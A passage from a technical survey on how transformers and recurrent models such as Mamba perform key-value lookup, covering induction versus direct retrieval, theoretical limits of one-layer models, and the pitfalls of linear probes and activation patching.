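The first pairs each position with the one before it, the second pairs each token with its label, and the third pairs each copied token with *u*(*t*), the direction that raises its logit. In this simplified model, the attention query is the stream itself, so the match score for C is *e*(C)<sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>K2</sub>*r*(C), which is about 1. Multiplying *W*<sub>K2</sub> by 5 would raise the score to the 5 used in the example.

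Bietti and colleagues trained models on sequences of characters in which certain trigger characters were always followed by the same character within a sequence, but by a different one in other sequences. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted these following characters with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. In a simplified two-layer model with many weights frozen at random values, the trained matrices came close to the three sums above. When the model also had a feed-forward layer, which could do part of the computation, the output matrix moved away from its sum later in training.

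### Direct retrieval and how to tell it from induction

In *direct retrieval*, one layer brings the answer to the query position, and no earlier layer has recorded the key at the value's position. The term comes from Arora and colleagues, who used it to describe recurrent models that solve associative recall in a single layer.

| | Induction | Direct retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| What the value's position holds just before the lookup | the value and its key | the value, without its key |
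| Attention layers in a plain transformer | at least two | one |
| Where restoring activations repairs a changed key | at the value | at the query, or at the key |

The last row describes the intervention that distinguishes them. Suppose a two-layer model answers 3, and a researcher changes the C at position 3 to H. The list no longer has a key that matches the query, so the probability of 3 drops sharply. The researcher then reruns the changed prompt, but at one position replaces the second layer's input with the activations from the original prompt.

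If doing this at position 4 repairs the answer, the first layer must have moved information about C to the value, which is induction. If doing it at position 9 repairs the answer, the first layer had already brought the result of the lookup to the query. If doing it at position 3 repairs the answer, the information about C had not yet moved, so the second layer does the whole lookup. Arora and colleagues found induction in transformers and direct retrieval in most of the recurrent designs that learned the task.

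The test shows where information is between layers, but not what happens within one. Arora and colleagues looked inside the layers of Mamba, one of the models that seemed to use direct retrieval, and found that its convolution usually moved the key's information to the *next* key in the list before the rest of the layer did the lookup. They called this induction too, because the model still links key and value before retrieving. It is not induction under the narrower definition used here, because the record is not at the value's position, but it is not really a one-step lookup either.

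Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model retrieves a value. In one of Cheng and colleagues' small hybrid models, strengthening the recurrent layer's memory left recall high but weakened the label at the value's position. The recurrent layer was now supplying the answer at the query position.

### What a single layer cannot do

Olsson and colleagues explain why a plain one-layer transformer has no induction heads. An attention score depends only on the contents of the stream at the attending position and at the position it attends to. In the first layer, the stream at position 4 contains only the token 3 and its position, so the score for position 4 cannot depend on the C before it.

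They tested this explanation by adding the missing information. In their modified models, each attention key is a mixture of the ordinary key at that position and the one before:

σ *k*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − σ) *k*<sub>j−1</sub>

Each head learns its own σ between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models began to use earlier text much better, which ordinary one-layer models never did.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a limit on size. In their task the model has to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. Suppose that a one-layer transformer has *h* heads, vectors of *m* numbers and *p* bits of precision for each number. If it solves the task for every sequence of length *n*, then

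*h* × *m* × *p* ≥ *c* × *n*

for some fixed constant *c*, even if the sequences use only three different symbols. A two-layer transformer can do it with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed size, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

The proof imagines two people running the transformer together. Alice knows the values in the list, each of them 0 or 1. Bob knows the keys, and therefore which value the query should return. An attention head's output is a weighted average, and in a single layer each token's contribution depends only on that token, its position and the query. Alice can therefore add up her tokens' contributions without knowing Bob's tokens, and send him the total in roughly *m* × *p* bits per head. Alice doesn't know which value Bob needs, so if he can always get the right one, her message must contain all the values and must grow with the list. The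 argument fails with a second layer, because by then the stream at Alice's positions also depends on Bob's keys.

The theorem holds for any encoding of positions and any processing after the attention layer. But it assumes limited precision and covers only models that are right on every possible sequence, so a model that makes occasional mistakes could be smaller. The limit also matters only when sequences are long compared with the size of the model. Each layer in Xu's 51-million-parameter models has 16 heads and a stream of 512 numbers, at 16 bits per number. The product of these three numbers is about 131,000, far more than the number of tokens in the prompts, so the theorem does not rule out one layer of that size doing the task at these lengths.

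Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, locate the difficulty more exactly. If each key and its value share one position, a single head with vectors of four numbers can look up any key in the list. If they occupy neighbouring positions, a one-layer model needs

*h* × *d* × *p* ≥ ⅓ *N* log *N*

where *d* is the length of its vectors and *N* the size of the vocabulary. Two layers with one head each and vectors of seven numbers are again enough. The first copies each key to its value's position, and the second does the one-layer lookup.

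Hampe and colleagues also construct a one-layer model that succeeds because it is large. Its attention head copies the entire list into the stream at the final position, and feed-forward layers find the answer there. For a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the stream would need 2,002 numbers. This would be direct retrieval that matches keys, so the absence of a second attention layer does not by itself prove that a model ignores keys.

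Their small models did not learn such a solution. With 100 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,000, one-layer models with 16 or 32 numbers per vector scored above 99% when the key and value shared a position, but only about 0.5% when they were in neighbouring positions. With 10 pairs and a vocabulary of 20, the best result for neighbouring positions was 21.7%. If all values are equally likely, a model that always returns the most frequent value in the list would score about 22%, so the models may have learned no matching at all.

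A separate limit applies to copying by position. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on relative distance cannot copy every string of up to five binary digits. The model has to look back a distance that depends on the length of the string, but one layer can look back only a fixed distance. Two layers can solve this task as well.

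### Why a planted code word can escape the limit

These limits don't apply to a prompt with only one code word. The size limit arises because Alice has to prepare for every question Bob might ask. If every prompt contains one code word and asks for it, she only needs to send which of the 512 words it is, which takes 9 bits however long the prompt is.

A single head can do this without any labels, by giving all 512 code words a high score and copying whichever one it finds.

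Xu's run with four important heads in the first layer fits this description. At the point where the model had to answer, these heads put between 14% and 27% of their attention on the code word, 42 to 95 times as much as on an average other position. In the worked example, those ratios would correspond to match scores of about 3.7 to 4.6. By the definitions above, these heads do direct retrieval, because first-layer heads have no labels to read. Xu compares them to induction heads because they look back to relevant earlier content.

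Later layers could still contribute. At the end of training, removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 94.1%, so those layers contribute little. This test did not cover the layers in between.

### A hard case: one layer that picks the right name

The definitions are harder to apply to a model from Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. The task is a bare version of the two-name task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used, which has prompts such as "When John and Mary went out, Mary gave a drink to". In the symbolic version, the prompt is a start marker, two different names, one of the two names again, and a second marker. The model has to give the name that appeared only once:

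John Mary Mary → John

John Mary John → Mary

A model with one layer, two heads, no MLP and a stream of eight numbers got every prompt right. With one head, it gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%.

Some arithmetic shows why one head is not enough. Suppose the head gives a weight *a* to each of the first two names and *b* to the third, and copies names with strength *g*. The correct name then scores *ga*, the repeated name *g*(*a* + *b*), and the absent names 0. The correct name beats the absent names only if *g* is positive, and it then beats the repeated name only if *b* is negative, which an attention weight never is. At best, the head can ignore the third name, which leaves the first two tied.

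A second head can subtract. The simplest solution would be for one head to add the first two names and the other to take away the third:

(John + Mary) − Mary = John

Adhikari found a variant of this. One head's output lay mostly along the sum of the two name vectors, and the other's mostly along the correct name minus the incorrect one. When the model adds the outputs, the incorrect name largely cancels:

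(John + Mary) + (John − Mary) = 2 John

The match is only approximate because the second head's output also contains some of the sum. The first head raises both names equally, which rules out the four absent names, and the second head determines the choice between John and Mary.

Adhikari describes this second head as attending to the repeated name in the third slot and to whichever of the first two names is the right answer. This description suggests that the head matches names, but attention scores in a single layer cannot do that. The score for John in the first slot is the same whether the third name is John or Mary, and so is the ratio of attention between the first two slots. Attention maps averaged over many pairs of names can still differ between the two kinds of prompt, because the third name changes the softmax denominator. The model therefore combines information from the two mentions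 of Mary only when it adds up the heads' outputs.

This is direct retrieval in that one layer brings the answer to the final position. But the model finds John by removing the repeated name, Mary, rather than by matching Mary as a key with John stored as its value. This works only because there are two candidates. In the list of letters and digits, removing C would leave 2, 3, 9 and 1 as candidates.

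This case also shows that behavioural tests can mislead. Changing the third name from Mary to John reverses the model's answer, so the answer depends on the query, but the model never looks up a pair. Perfect accuracy also doesn't show that the rule extends to new prompts, because there are only 60 possible prompts with six names, and every training batch contained all of them.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which could have learned induction. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second head's attention queries lowered accuracy by about 100%, and removing its contribution to the values lowered it by 93%. Removing its contribution to the keys, which induction depends on, lowered accuracy by only 27%. The 2025 version therefore describes the two layers as interacting through queries and values. But the published version, Adhikari (2026), describes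 the interaction as mainly between queries and keys, which could reflect a new result or only a change of terms.

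## What linear probes show and what they cannot

A lookup produces intermediate results that never appear in the model's output. For example, an induction circuit records the label C at the position of the value 3. Researchers usually use linear probes to search the activations for such results.

### What a probe computes

Let *h* be the activation vector at one layer and position, with *d* numbers, and let *y* be a variable with *K* possible values. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define a linear probe as a classifier that gives the *K* values the probabilities

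softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

Here, for each value, the matrix *A* has one row of *d* weights and *b* has one constant. Each row is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a value by how far *h* extends in that value's direction. Researchers run a trained model on many prompts, save *h* and the true *y* for each, and fit *A* and *b* without changing the model.

In the list A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the useful variables to probe for are the queried key (C), the position of the matching pair (second) and the selected value (3). At the final position, a probe can trivially read the key before the first layer, because the token there is C. Reading the value is more informative, because only an attention head can have moved it there. The position of the match may never be readable, because an induction head can copy the 3 without copying its position. In the word-pair models, for example, the matching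 step is hard to read with a probe.

### Readable information and used information

A probe can decode information that the model does not use. The previous-token head in the induction example labels every position, so a probe at position 6 could read the label F perfectly. But the query is C, so the model would still answer 3 if that label were missing.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, split the output of Gemma-2-2B's MLPs into many small features to separate the information a probe reads from the information the model uses to choose its next token. Removing the features that mattered only to a toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for a truthfulness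 probe, where removing the probe's features changed 25% of the tokens.

A probe can also miss information that the model uses. If the information is spread thinly over many directions, the probe may have too few examples to find the right weights. The information may also be encoded nonlinearly. For example, suppose that a stream holds two keys as numbers *q* and *k*, each either +1 or −1, and that they match when *qk* = 1. A linear probe computes a score *aq* + *bk* + *c*, which averages *c* over both the matching and the non-matching cases, so the score doesn't reliably distinguish them. Attention can detect a match because it multiplies queries by keys.

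Trained networks sometimes store information nonlinearly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes small recurrent networks trained to memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest encoded the token at each position in the magnitude of a vector instead of its direction, so no linear subspace isolated any one token. Larger networks used a separate subspace for each position.

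### Checking the probe itself

A probe's training and test activations should come from different prompts. If a prompt contains several questions about one list, the activations for those questions have a lot in common, and a probe may do well on a new question partly because it was trained on activations involving the same list.

A high score on new prompts can still reflect what the probe has learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang measured this with *control tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising words and memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

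A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Controls can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

In most retrieval tests the pairs are new in every prompt, so memorising words would not help a probe find the value. The greater danger is that the probe does the lookup itself. In the one-layer construction by Hampe and colleagues, the final position holds the entire list before any matching has happened, and a probe with hidden layers could learn to search it, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

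Some studies use *shuffled labels* as a simpler control. Shuffling breaks every link between activations and labels, so the probe should fall to about chance on new prompts. This can expose a flaw in the procedure, but it does not measure how much a probe can memorise. Other controls test for one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning recover the answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control for this shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

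### Probing every step of a chain of lookups

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these checks to a task of repeated lookups. Each prompt lists the 16 arrows of a random cycle in shuffled order, for example 3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2 and 2 → 9, then gives a start node and a number of hops. Four hops from 3 lead through 11, 6 and 2 to the answer, 9. Each arrow pairs a key with a value, and that value is the next key. The training data did not label the nodes along the way.

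The main model was a *looped* transformer, which passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly. It ran a four-layer block eight times and had 3.2 million parameters. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary transformer with 32 different layers and 25.7 million parameters.

The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer and hop, reading the position just before the answer. They used 5,000 new prompts with five queries each, training the probes on 4,000 prompts and testing them on the other 1,000. With 16 nodes, chance accuracy is about 6%. They counted a node as readable once the probe's accuracy beat a shuffled-label probe's by at least 50 points. For four-hop queries, the table gives the first layer at which each node became readable in models trained at the same learning rate.

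| Model and run | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

All six models answered at least 98% of the queries correctly. In the looped models, the nodes appeared through the middle of the computation, roughly one per pass through the block. In the ordinary models, nearly all appeared in the last eight layers.

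The controls support these readings. Shuffled-label probes never scored above 19%, and probes on an untrained looped model stayed within 0.8 points of chance. The untrained-model control used an earlier, weaker split, in which the researchers divided the 25,000 queries at random instead of dividing the prompts. With 80% of queries in the training set, a test query has a 99.8% chance of sharing its prompt with at least one training query. This flaw seems to have mattered little. For the one looped run probed with both splits, the weaker split gave layers 8, 12, 16 and 16, and the stricter one gave 8, 11, 15 and 16. The results agree, given that the weaker version read only every fourth layer.

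Other results show that the information probes can read may differ from the information a model uses. One looped model, with a two-layer block used 16 times, answered 99% of eight-hop queries even though linear probes could never read the nodes for hops 2 to 7. It may have stored them in a form that linear probes miss, or found the answer some other way. Conversely, probes could still read a node for about two passes after the walk had moved past it. One model's own output layer, applied early, gave such nodes a probability of at most 10%.

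To test whether the models use the nodes that probes can read, Sesodia and colleagues copied activations from a second prompt with the same cycle but a different start. When they did this after the second pass, three of five runs gave the second prompt's answer at least 97% of the time, so the copied activations affect the answer. But if the model uses the node it has reached as the key for its next lookup, it should also continue from a copied node along the arrows of a *different* cycle. Only one of the five runs did this above chance, and in at most 19% of cases. The evidence that the models use the readable nodes as keys is therefore weak.

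### Deleting what the probe found

A common test of use is to delete the direction that a probe reads and see whether the model gets worse. If *w* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting the direction a probe reads usually fails to delete the variable. Suppose that an activation stores *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second number. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs *y*. In a small Mamba model that tracked whether a string had an odd or even number of 1s, a probe was 98.7% accurate before the deletion, and a newly trained one was 98.8% accurate afterwards.

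Jiang's alternative, based on earlier work, is to delete a direction, train a new probe, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting many directions can do damage by itself, so the control deletes the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task, deleting one direction had barely reduced the models' accuracy. Deleting about 96 of the 128 directions removed 94.5% of four-layer transformers' above-chance accuracy, while deleting random directions removed 0.1%. A new probe was still right 66% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the erasure was incomplete.

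In one Mamba run, by contrast, linear probes performed at chance after 23 deletions in the last layer, but the model still solved the task. The model's output depends entirely on that layer, so the information must have survived there in a form that linear probes could not detect.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that deleting the directions for nesting depth and distance had almost no effect on a model that processes brackets, while blocking attention to the most recent open bracket ruined its performance. The effect of blocking attention is good evidence that the model needs that bracket. But if newly trained probes can still read depth or distance after the deletion, then by Jiang's argument the null result does not show that the model can work without them.

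### A dispute over a readable map

Researchers currently disagree about structure that is visible in plots of a model's activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk over the grid, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before, and measured how much probability the model assigned to valid next words. They also averaged each word's recent activations and plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid.

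To measure this, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the averages of neighbouring words. The total was lowest shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first learns the structure of the grid and then uses it to predict.

They considered whether the model could simply be copying neighbours from earlier in the walk. Under their formula, the chance that one of *n* words has appeared within *l* tokens is

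1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*l*</sup>

For 16 words, copying that works perfectly after one sighting would reach 99.8% accuracy after 100 tokens, but the model needs about 1,000 tokens to reach 90%. Neither this version nor one that needs two sightings fitted the accuracy curves measured on other graphs. These results rule out perfect copying after one or two sightings, but not a weaker form that improves with repetition.

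In the LessWrong post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (March 2026), Arditi argues that copying is enough to solve the task. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so predicting a word that followed the current word earlier always gives a valid answer. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 30%, while removing 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The plot still looked like a grid with the induction heads removed, but not with the previous-token heads removed.

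Arditi proposes that the map is a by-product of the labels that previous-token heads write. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is the vector for word *i*, averaging over many occurrences adds the mean of its neighbours' vectors:

*e*<sub>i</sub> + (1/*n*<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>j</sub> *e*<sub>j</sub>

where the sum runs over the *n*<sub>i</sub> neighbours of word *i*. Take random vectors of length 1, almost at right angles to each other, and the four inner words of the grid, which have four neighbours each. After mixing, the cosine similarity of two adjacent inner words is about 0.4, compared with 0.1 for two diagonal ones. Applying this step once to random vectors was enough to produce a grid in the plot. It does not explain why the grid appears so late in the context, since previous-token heads work from the start, and Arditi acknowledges this.

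Two experiments, however, give causal evidence that the model uses the map. Park and colleagues had already moved a word's activation along the two plotted directions to the location of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new location 57% of the time, up from 17%, and they described this as a partial causal role. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, reproduced the map and deleted three directions that carried it. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how the heads do the task.

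The directions clearly matter, but that does not show that the model uses the shape of the map. If Arditi is right, the same directions carry the labels that induction heads match against, so deleting them would disrupt induction even if the model never used the grid layout. The random control is also lenient, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain very little of the activation, whereas Ransome chose the deleted directions because the activation varies a lot along them.

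Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring, and found the maps of the two graphs in separate sets of directions. They also copied late activations from a prompt about one graph into a prompt about the other. The model then favoured neighbours from the first graph, even when the two words had never been adjacent in the second prompt. They take this as evidence against pure copying. But the activations came from a 1,400-token walk, long enough to cross each of the grid's 24 connections about 58 times. The activations could therefore already contain predictions that induction heads had copied from that walk.

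A better test would ask for something that no earlier step in the walk shows. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "two steps down", and asked the model to apply it to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families got about 40% right, although their activations reflected the grid. Some got more than 75% right when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. This suggests that the models could make little use of the map beyond predicting neighbours. That fits Arditi's account, although Lepori and colleagues did not test Llama-3.1-8B.

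## Tracing the lookup by swapping activations

Researchers trace how information moves from the prompt to the answer using *interchange interventions*, in which they replace an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another and observe how the output changes. Deleting a direction can show that a model needs some information, but not where that information goes. Interchange interventions are also called activation patching or causal tracing.

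### Three runs of the model

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the method into three runs. For the list A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, they would be:

1. Run the original list and save the activations. A model that can do the task gives 3 a high probability.
2. Run a corrupted list, A 2 H 3 F 9 D 1 C. No key matches the query now, so the probability of 3 drops.
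3. Run the corrupted list again, but at one layer and position put back the activation from the first run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The result is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

recovery = (*p*<sub>restored</sub> − *p*<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (*p*<sub>original</sub> − *p*<sub>corrupted</sub>)

If the three probabilities are 100% for the original list, 5% for the corrupted one and 81% after the restoration, the recovery is 76/95, or 80%.

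Restoring an activation can repair the answer only if the activation contains something that depends on C and that later layers use. In a two-layer model, the position at which restoring the second layer's input repairs the answer therefore depends on how the model does the lookup. It is position 4 under induction, position 9 if the first layer has already done the lookup, and position 3 if the second layer still has to do it.

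The choice of layer matters as much as the position. Restoring position 3 before the first layer always works because it puts C back into the list, and restoring position 9 after the last layer always works because the model reads its answer there. We can therefore distinguish the mechanisms only by restoring activations at the layers in between.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, followed this movement through a ten-layer transformer without MLPs. They trained it to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the final position.

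### The choice of corrupted prompt

A swap can trace only information that differs between the two prompts. Suppose a researcher changes the query instead of the key, so that the corrupted list ends in F. Restoring position 9 before the second layer will then repair the answer in an induction model, because it puts back the C that the second layer matches against the labels. It will also repair the answer in a model whose first layer has already retrieved the 3, so the researcher cannot use this corruption to distinguish the two mechanisms.

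Zhang and Nanda found a similar dependence in GPT-2 small on a task where the model chooses between two names. When they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, restoring heads one at a time failed to identify most of the three main heads that supply the answer. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names, almost every version of the method identified all three. Cheng and colleagues use a different corruption for each step of induction. They change the key and swap activations at the value to find where a model records the key. They exchange the keys of two pairs and swap activations at the query to find the matching step.

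Measuring success by the correct answer's probability can also hide heads that lower that answer's score. If the corruption has already cut the probability to 3%, restoring such a head can lower it by at most 3 more percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known heads of this kind when they measured probability, but found both when they measured the logit difference.

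Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the important tokens. This can disturb the model in ways that no real text would. In ordinary sentences, the main heads in GPT-2 small put 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise added, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct their attention recovered the whole logit difference when the prompt was corrupted with an ordinary name, but only 49% of it when the prompt was corrupted with noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing a token with a similar one wherever possible.

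A swap between two natural prompts can still produce an unnatural activation, especially if it replaces only part of a vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, 1.41*r* from the origin. Such an activation is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway that ordinary prompts never use, and the result may then appear to confirm a hypothesis about how the model normally works.

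Replacing the whole vector at a position avoids that problem, since the model did produce the vector on some prompt. The combination of vectors across positions can still be unusual. After a restoration at position 4 of the example, the value carries the label C although the token before it is H. As a precaution, Cheng and colleagues rescale each swapped-in vector to the size of the one it replaces.

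Another precaution is to measure how unusual the new activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, computes the activation's distance from the average of ordinary activations, in units of their spread. By default, it flags any distance above 2. This threshold seems much too strict for long vectors. If ordinary activations follow a Gaussian distribution over 512 numbers, their typical distance from the average is √512, or about 23, in these units.

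### Seven architectures on the same list

Arora and colleagues used interchange interventions to compare seven architectures on the 32-pair lists with 8,192 possible keys and values. One, which they call Attention, is an ordinary transformer with a single attention head per layer. The other six need less computation because they replace full attention with convolutions, a recurrent state or a combination of the two. All the main models have two layers. They trained each architecture from scratch at widths of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 numbers per position, tried a range of learning rates, and kept the best run for each width.

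They then corrupted the queried key and restored the second layer's input one position at a time. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer at width 256, in percent.

| Architecture | Original list | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
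| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention failed at width 16, scoring 1.9%, but scored at least 99.9% at width 32 and above. In all of those wider models, swapping the activation at the value restored the answer, as induction predicts. Based, which has a convolution layer followed by a simplified attention layer, behaved in the same way. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, swapping the activation at the query restored the answer, so the first layer had already done the lookup. BaseConv and H3 did not learn the task, so there was no lookup to trace, and BaseConv's score of 8.5% barely changed when the key was changed.

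The layer that does the lookup can vary with width within one architecture. Mamba at width 32 gave the correct answer a probability of 74.4%, and swapping the activation at the key restored most of it (70.9%), which means that the second layer did the lookup. At widths 64, 128 and 256, the first layer did it.

Two further experiments support these readings. If Mamba's first layer does the whole lookup, one layer should be enough. One-layer Mamba at width 256 answered 96% of the lists correctly, compared with 91% for two layers, while one-layer Attention failed. In the second experiment, Arora and colleagues retrained all seven architectures without position vectors, which they had mistakenly given to all of them instead of only Attention. Attention's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6% at width 256. This fits the account of induction, in which the previous-token head finds its target by position.

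### What the convolution does inside Mamba

At first, these results suggested that Mamba retrieves a value without linking it to its key beforehand, but swaps between layers cannot show what happens inside a layer. Each Mamba layer mixes positions in two stages. A short convolution blends each position with the three before it, then a recurrence reads the blended sequence and updates a fixed-size state.

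Arora and colleagues varied the length of Mamba's convolution. Mamba failed to learn the lists when it had no convolution or one that covered only the current token. Its performance jumped when the convolution covered two tokens, the shortest length that includes the previous token.

They then restored activations inside the layer, just after the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the information about the corrupted key was at the *next* key in the list, which in the example is F at position 5. A convolution over four tokens covers 2, C, 3 and F at that position, so it can pass C and 3 to the recurrence together. In the tenth model, the information was at the value, in the second layer. Mamba therefore does link each key to its value before the lookup, and Arora and colleagues revised their first reading.

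Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, write out how a single layer can do both steps. Their simplified model has a convolution over two tokens, which places each token's vector *x*<sub>j</sub> beside that of its predecessor, *x*<sub>j−1</sub>. The recurrence adds up the products of these pairs in its state:

*H* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j−1</sub><sup>T</sup>

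Multiplying the state by the query *q* gives

*Hq* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> (*x*<sub>j−1</sub> · *q*)

If the vectors of different tokens are at right angles, every term vanishes except the one whose predecessor is C, and the result is the vector for 3. With fewer dimensions, the vectors are not all exactly at right angles, so the other terms leave some noise. Koren and colleagues show that the state size times the model's width has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. When they translated a trained model's state back into tokens, they approximately recovered the key–value pairs in the prompt. The state is the same kind of sum that Bietti and colleagues found in trained weight matrices, but Mamba builds it while reading the prompt.

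In this construction the link forms at the value, whereas Arora and colleagues usually found it at the next key. The length of the convolution may explain the difference. At position 5, a convolution over two tokens covers only 3 and F, so it can combine C with 3 only at position 4. A longer convolution can combine them at either position.

How much a recurrent model needs the convolution depends on its design and training. Boesch and Wee added a four-token convolution to two one-layer recurrent models and tested them on 32 pairs. One model's score rose from 52% to 98%, and the other's, a small version of Mamba-2, rose from 15% to 59%. Their learning-rate check suggests that training accounted for much of the first model's apparent need for the convolution, but not the second's.

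### When the key and value are not neighbours

In a plain list, linking each token to the one before it is enough to look up a value. Associative Treecall, the random-grammar task from Arora and colleagues, removes the fixed spacing that makes this work. The last symbol of every phrase in a document is the "parent" of the others, so if a phrase is *p q r*, the queries *p* and *q* should both return *r*. Phrases can contain smaller phrases, so the distance between a key and its value varies. The experiments used 20 symbols and grammar rules that produce up to five symbols each.

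The architectures mostly used the same mechanisms as before. Restoring the value again repaired most of the answer in Attention and Based. This time it also did so in BaseConv, which had failed on the lists. Mamba and the remaining architectures still used direct retrieval. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width.

Without its convolution, Mamba had failed to learn the lists, but it still reached 93.4% on the tree task at width 256. Restoring the activation at the value now repaired the answer, so the model had learned two-layer induction, as transformers do, with its first recurrence recording the key at the value. Mamba can therefore use either mechanism, depending on the task and on which of its parts are available.

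The tree task is a less pure test of retrieval than the lists. The grammar makes some parents more likely than others, so a model can often guess correctly from what it remembers of the training data. A one-layer transformer got 75% right, and a two-layer one got 96%. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues kept 20% of the query–answer combinations out of training. A transformer of width 256 then scored 96% on familiar combinations and 68% on new ones. Restoration usually showed the same mechanism for familiar and new combinations, but BaseConv relied on induction much less for the new ones.

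### Which layers ask and which answer in hybrid models

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) swap activations in released language models that combine two kinds of attention. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, in eight groups of four that they call blocks. In each block, the first three layers use linear attention, a form of recurrence, and the fourth uses full attention. Each prompt gives a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", asks "What is the value of mango?", and starts the answer with "The value of mango is".

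In the lists of symbols, the final token is the key, but here it is only the formatting mark after "is". The model therefore has to bring "mango" to the final position before a head there can look for it.

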